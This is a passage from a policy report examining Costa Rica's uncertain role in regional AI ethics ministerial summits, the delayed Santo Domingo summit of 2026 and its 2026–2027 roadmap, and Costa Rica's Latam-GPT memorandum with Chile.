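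Bogantes, the minister, does not appear in the register. One entry has an official joining a "presidential and ministerial" tour of Korea and Japan in August, but no entry lists a minister on that tour. Ministers' travel may therefore be recorded elsewhere, so Bogantes's absence from the register does not rule out a trip.

A diplomat could also have represented Costa Rica without appearing in MICITT's records. Observatorio de la Política Internacional's *Boletín N°103* (2025), a university review of Costa Rican foreign policy, summarises the country's multilateral meetings from September to November 2024 and does not include the Montevideo summit. But this part of the review is based on the foreign ministry's announcements, so it could easily have missed a meeting the ministry did not publicise.

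Together, the records make it somewhat more likely that Vega stayed away than that he attended, but they reveal much less about whether Costa Rica sent anyone else. Vega's calendar for October 2024, the missing travel agreements or a list of participants from Agesic could settle the matter.

If Costa Rica was absent, the reason is also unknown. Opposition to the process seems unlikely, since the country had endorsed it in Cartagena two months earlier. Money is a possible reason, since outside organisations paid the airfare for seven of Vega's eight recorded trips that year. It is unclear whether UNESCO or CAF offered to pay for Costa Rica to attend in Montevideo.

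### The other Santiago Declaration

A month after the Montevideo summit, Vega was in Chile for the approval of a different Santiago Declaration. MICITT's calendar lists him at the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean on 7 and 8 November 2024, with the approval of the declaration on the second day. According to the travel register, the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean paid for his flights and expenses.

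This conference is part of the eLAC process, which covers digital policy in general. In the *Declaración de Santiago* of November 2024, the governments acknowledged the region's joint efforts on AI governance and also addressed issues such as internet access. The calendar gives only the short title, "Declaración de Santiago", so a reader could easily mistake the entry for evidence of work on the 2023 declaration. The entry shows that Vega was active in regional digital diplomacy that autumn, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about Montevideo.

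## The Santo Domingo summit of June 2026 and the months before it

The third summit took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months after the second, although the ministers in Montevideo had agreed to meet every year. According to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), the 20 countries at the Montevideo summit unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host. The organisers first planned to keep to the yearly schedule, and on 15 September 2025 Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates as 2 and 3 October, almost exactly a year after Montevideo.

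OGTIC, the Dominican government's technology office, was organising the summit with UNESCO and CAF. Their reason for postponing it is unknown, but the announcement came less than three weeks before the planned opening, which suggests a late change of plan rather than slow preparation.

Most of the first roadmap's products were due by October 2025, but because of the delay, ministers could not review them at a summit until more than eight months later.

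### What the working group delivered under Uruguay

Uruguay was leading the group in June 2025, when Presidencia de Uruguay (2025) authorised two Agesic officials to attend UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Bangkok. The travel order cites Uruguay's presidency of the group as a reason for the trip but does not mention progress on the roadmap.

The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), which summarises the text ministers adopted at the third summit, is the best evidence of what the group delivered. The ministers welcomed the results of the first roadmap and said it had enabled progress in developing regional instruments for AI governance. "Progress" could refer to a finished guide or an unfinished one, and the summary does not list any of the eleven products as complete.

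Some of the plans for 2026–2027 suggest that earlier work was unfinished. The first roadmap included a subgroup on disinformation amplified by AI, and in 2026 governments agreed to set up a group of specialists on the same subject. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) describes this group as new. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that she expected the second roadmap to produce practical tools for designing and evaluating regulation. The working group had planned a method for much the same purpose in 2024, so either it had not finished the method or UNESCO wanted to take it further. The working group evidently did some work under Uruguay, but there is no confirmation that it completed any particular product.

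### The San José dialogue of December 2025

While the summit was on hold, MICITT and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) hosted the bank's first *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* in San José on 4 and 5 December 2025. Delegations from more than 20 countries attended.

The organisers wanted to move towards a regional roadmap for the responsible use of AI in the public sector. Participants discussed uses in health care, the courts, public security and administrative services. The country delegations also met separately in subregional technical groups to compare priorities and define joint actions. The delegations had chosen the topics beforehand from a set of options. The IDB's announcement, issued during the meeting, presents the roadmap as a goal and does not show that the delegations agreed on one.

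Bogantes was among the speakers on both days and was due to moderate a session for regional authorities and international organisations with Paula Acosta of the IDB. In the announcement, she linked the meeting to Costa Rica's national strategy and said it allowed the country to move forward with its neighbours on a common roadmap.

Costa Rica, the OECD and the IDB also hosted a related workshop for the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which offers guidance on designing and carrying out AI policies. Costa Rica had promoted the toolkit as chair of the OECD's 2025 ministerial council meeting. Participants were to discuss obstacles to trustworthy AI in the region and comment on the features of the toolkit's online platform. The toolkit overlaps with the method for designing regulation in the working group's first roadmap. There is no evidence that MICITT chose one over the other, though a ministry with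 a small AI team might well prefer the one it had helped to start.

As far as the records show, the dialogue did not come out of the summits. The IDB's announcement does not mention them, and the agenda lists no speaker from UNESCO or CAF. Uruguay sent two Agesic officials, but Presidencia de Uruguay's travel order of November 2025 does not mention the working group, although its order for Bangkok five months earlier did. Many of the same governments were probably discussing similar questions at the dialogue and the summits, with different sponsors.

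The joint presentation by Bogantes Zamora and Salazar lists another regional dialogue, in May 2026, among Costa Rica's international activities. The dialogue was meant to give Latin America and the Caribbean a common voice before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It may have been the second edition that the IDB had announced for 2026 or a separate event, and it is unclear whether it took place. The presentation also mentions Costa Rica's active participation in UNESCO, but not the ministerial summits.

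### Costa Rica's agreement to join Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a Chilean-led project to build a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that reflects the cultures and languages of Latin America and the Caribbean. MICITT joined the project through a memorandum of understanding with Chile's science ministry.

The date of the memorandum is uncertain. El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project* reports that the two ministries signed it remotely on a Thursday but does not give the date. Aldo Valle had replaced Etcheverry as Chile's science minister by then, so the signing came well after the Santiago summit.

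The main terms are as follows:

- Each country names a technical counterpart within 30 days of the memorandum's entry into force. Chile's is CENIA, its national AI centre, and Costa Rica's is MICITT's research, development and innovation directorate.
- The counterparts coordinate scientific, technological and cultural institutions and add national datasets to a shared regional collection.
- The two countries work together on the model's design, on standards for the ethical use of data, and on ways to test whether the model represents the region's diversity.
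- The memorandum lasts one year, with automatic extensions for up to four years, and involves no additional financial commitments.

Without new money, Costa Rica's contribution will depend on staff time and the data its institutions are willing to share. Even so, the memorandum is more specific than anything Costa Rica is known to have accepted at the summits, because it assigns a task to a particular directorate and sets a deadline for the first step.

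The project fits the complaint that ministers made in Santiago about Latin Americans supplying only raw data and annotation. But El Ciudadano does not connect the memorandum with the summits, and the first roadmap did not include a language model. UNESCO has a separate link to the project through an agreement on AI literacy with CENIA, the Chilean centre. Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards* reports that Latam-GPT will support education ministries and UNESCO's regional AI observatory. The agreement is not evidence that the working group had any part in Costa Rica's decision to join.

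### The Santo Domingo Declaration

Ministers and senior officials from more than 20 countries attended the June summit, according to SciDev.Net. In the Santo Domingo Declaration, they approved a roadmap for 2026–2027 and described it as a move from planning to implementation. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) emphasised "concrete priorities" and stronger arrangements for cooperation.

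The Montevideo Declaration already included two of the main institutional decisions, a permanent working group and annual summits. Repeating the commitment to annual summits made sense after the long gap, but nothing in the OECD's summary suggests that the ministers planned for a host missing the date. They made the working group responsible for monitoring the roadmap, updating its products periodically and coordinating with other networks. The summary does not mention an intergovernmental council.

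The Dominican Republic took over the group's presidency from Uruguay at the end of the summit. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the Dominican term as 2026–2027, whereas the ministers in Montevideo had set no term for Uruguay.

At the summit, Dominican vice-president Raquel Peña announced that President Luis Abinader would soon approve by decree a code of AI ethics covering how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. According to Ensegundos.do's *RD dará paso histórico* (2026), OGTIC and the government's ethics office wrote the code with the participation of more than 100 organisations and support from the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society.

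### The 2026–2027 roadmap

The second roadmap covers the same five areas as the first and again gives governments twelve months, which would end around June 2027. The OECD lists some of the planned products, several of which continue subjects from 2024.

| Subject | 2024–2025 roadmap | 2026–2027 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | A subgroup of the working group | A regional group of specialists and a rapid-response playbook |
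| Gender | Exchanges on women in AI and a policy guide | An open online course on taking gender into account in AI |
| Data | Recommendations on governing training data | A regional standard for data infrastructure |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing | Studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes |

More of the new products are ones officials could use directly, such as a course or a playbook, which supports the ministers' claim to be moving towards implementation. Progress on infrastructure is less obvious, because governments were still planning studies and workshops, some of them on data sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out uses of data). The OECD's list is not exhaustive, so it is unclear what became of other subjects from the first roadmap, such as discrimination in AI for public security.

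The plans on disinformation are the most detailed. The regional group will bring together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. The playbook will cover what to do when an incident occurs. SciDev.Net quotes Burbano as saying that the region is increasingly exposed because it holds frequent elections and uses social networks heavily.

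Luciana Benotti, an AI researcher at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, said there is no mathematical way to distinguish true from false information produced by generative models. If she is right, the group will have to rely more on human fact-checking and a quick public response than on detection software. Benotti also warned that AI was making it harder for technology graduates to find junior jobs, and called for regional coordination on workers' rights. The future of work is one of the roadmap's five areas, but none of the products the OECD lists is about jobs.

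The gender course and the data standard both depend on what governments do next. The OECD describes the course as training on gender and AI, while SciDev.Net lists an open course on AI skills and gender training as separate items. The standard could make it easier for countries to exchange data, which ministers in Santiago had called only "positive". Its effect will depend on how many countries adopt it, and it is unclear whether any government promised to do so.

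### "Sovereignty" and national policies

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, did not attend the summit. He supported the regional agreement and welcomed the work on disinformation, but criticised the absence of the word "sovereignty", by which he meant using knowledge generated by and for the region.

The word is also missing from the OECD's summary of the declaration. This is consistent with what Lecumberry said but does not confirm it, because a summary may leave out words that are in the full text.

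The idea was familiar to people around the summit. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a side event that the ethics organisation held with UNESCO to prepare a position paper for the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. At a preparatory meeting, Adriana Baravalle of Universidad Austral argued that without sovereignty over data and infrastructure, the region's countries would remain subordinate in the digital economy. Bogantes had also spoken of "technological sovereignty" when Costa Rica joined Latam-GPT.

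Adding the word to the declaration would not by itself have given the region more control over its technology. Lecumberry's criticism would be stronger if it focused on resources. Governments need computing power and skilled people to build AI from regional knowledge, and the known infrastructure products are mostly studies and workshops. The data standard would help somewhat, but the OECD's summary does not mention any money for shared computing.

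Burbano said that the most important indicator for UNESCO is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete public policies, rather than how many documents they produce. This is a demanding standard for a process whose first roadmap consisted largely of documents, and UNESCO deserves credit because one of its own officials set it.

Burbano's test is also hard to apply, because a national policy may have causes other than the summits. Costa Rica's strategy would count, but MICITT had promised it before the first summit. The Dominican code would count too, once approved. Ensegundos.do reports that the code will follow UNESCO's principles, but the Open Government Partnership also helped with it. To use the test fairly, UNESCO would need to ask what each government did differently because of the summits.

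### Costa Rica and the third summit

Neither SciDev.Net nor the OECD lists the countries that took part in the Santo Domingo summit, so it is unclear whether Costa Rica attended or endorsed the declaration. Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 independent states, so Costa Rica could easily be missing from the count of "more than 20". Its involvement in Santiago and Cartagena makes attendance plausible, but its presence in Montevideo is doubtful.

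Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026) reported in October that more than 20 countries had approved a text with almost the same name at a different meeting in the same city. A list of countries from that meeting would not settle the question.

It is also unclear who led MICITT at the time. Bogantes was still minister when she and Salazar gave their presentation, which looked ahead to events in May 2026, but Costa Rica's presidential term ended on 8 May, nearly seven weeks before the summit, and ministers do not automatically stay on under a new president. The same uncertainty applies to Vega, who had done most of the recorded regional work. A change of government could have made it harder for the ministry to prepare for the summit, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

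There is no evidence that Costa Rica took on a task under the new roadmap. The OECD's summary does not assign the products to particular countries, and the only national role on record is the Dominican presidency of the working group. MICITT's experience with the San José dialogue and Latam-GPT would be relevant to the work on regulation and data, but it is unknown whether the ministry offered to contribute.
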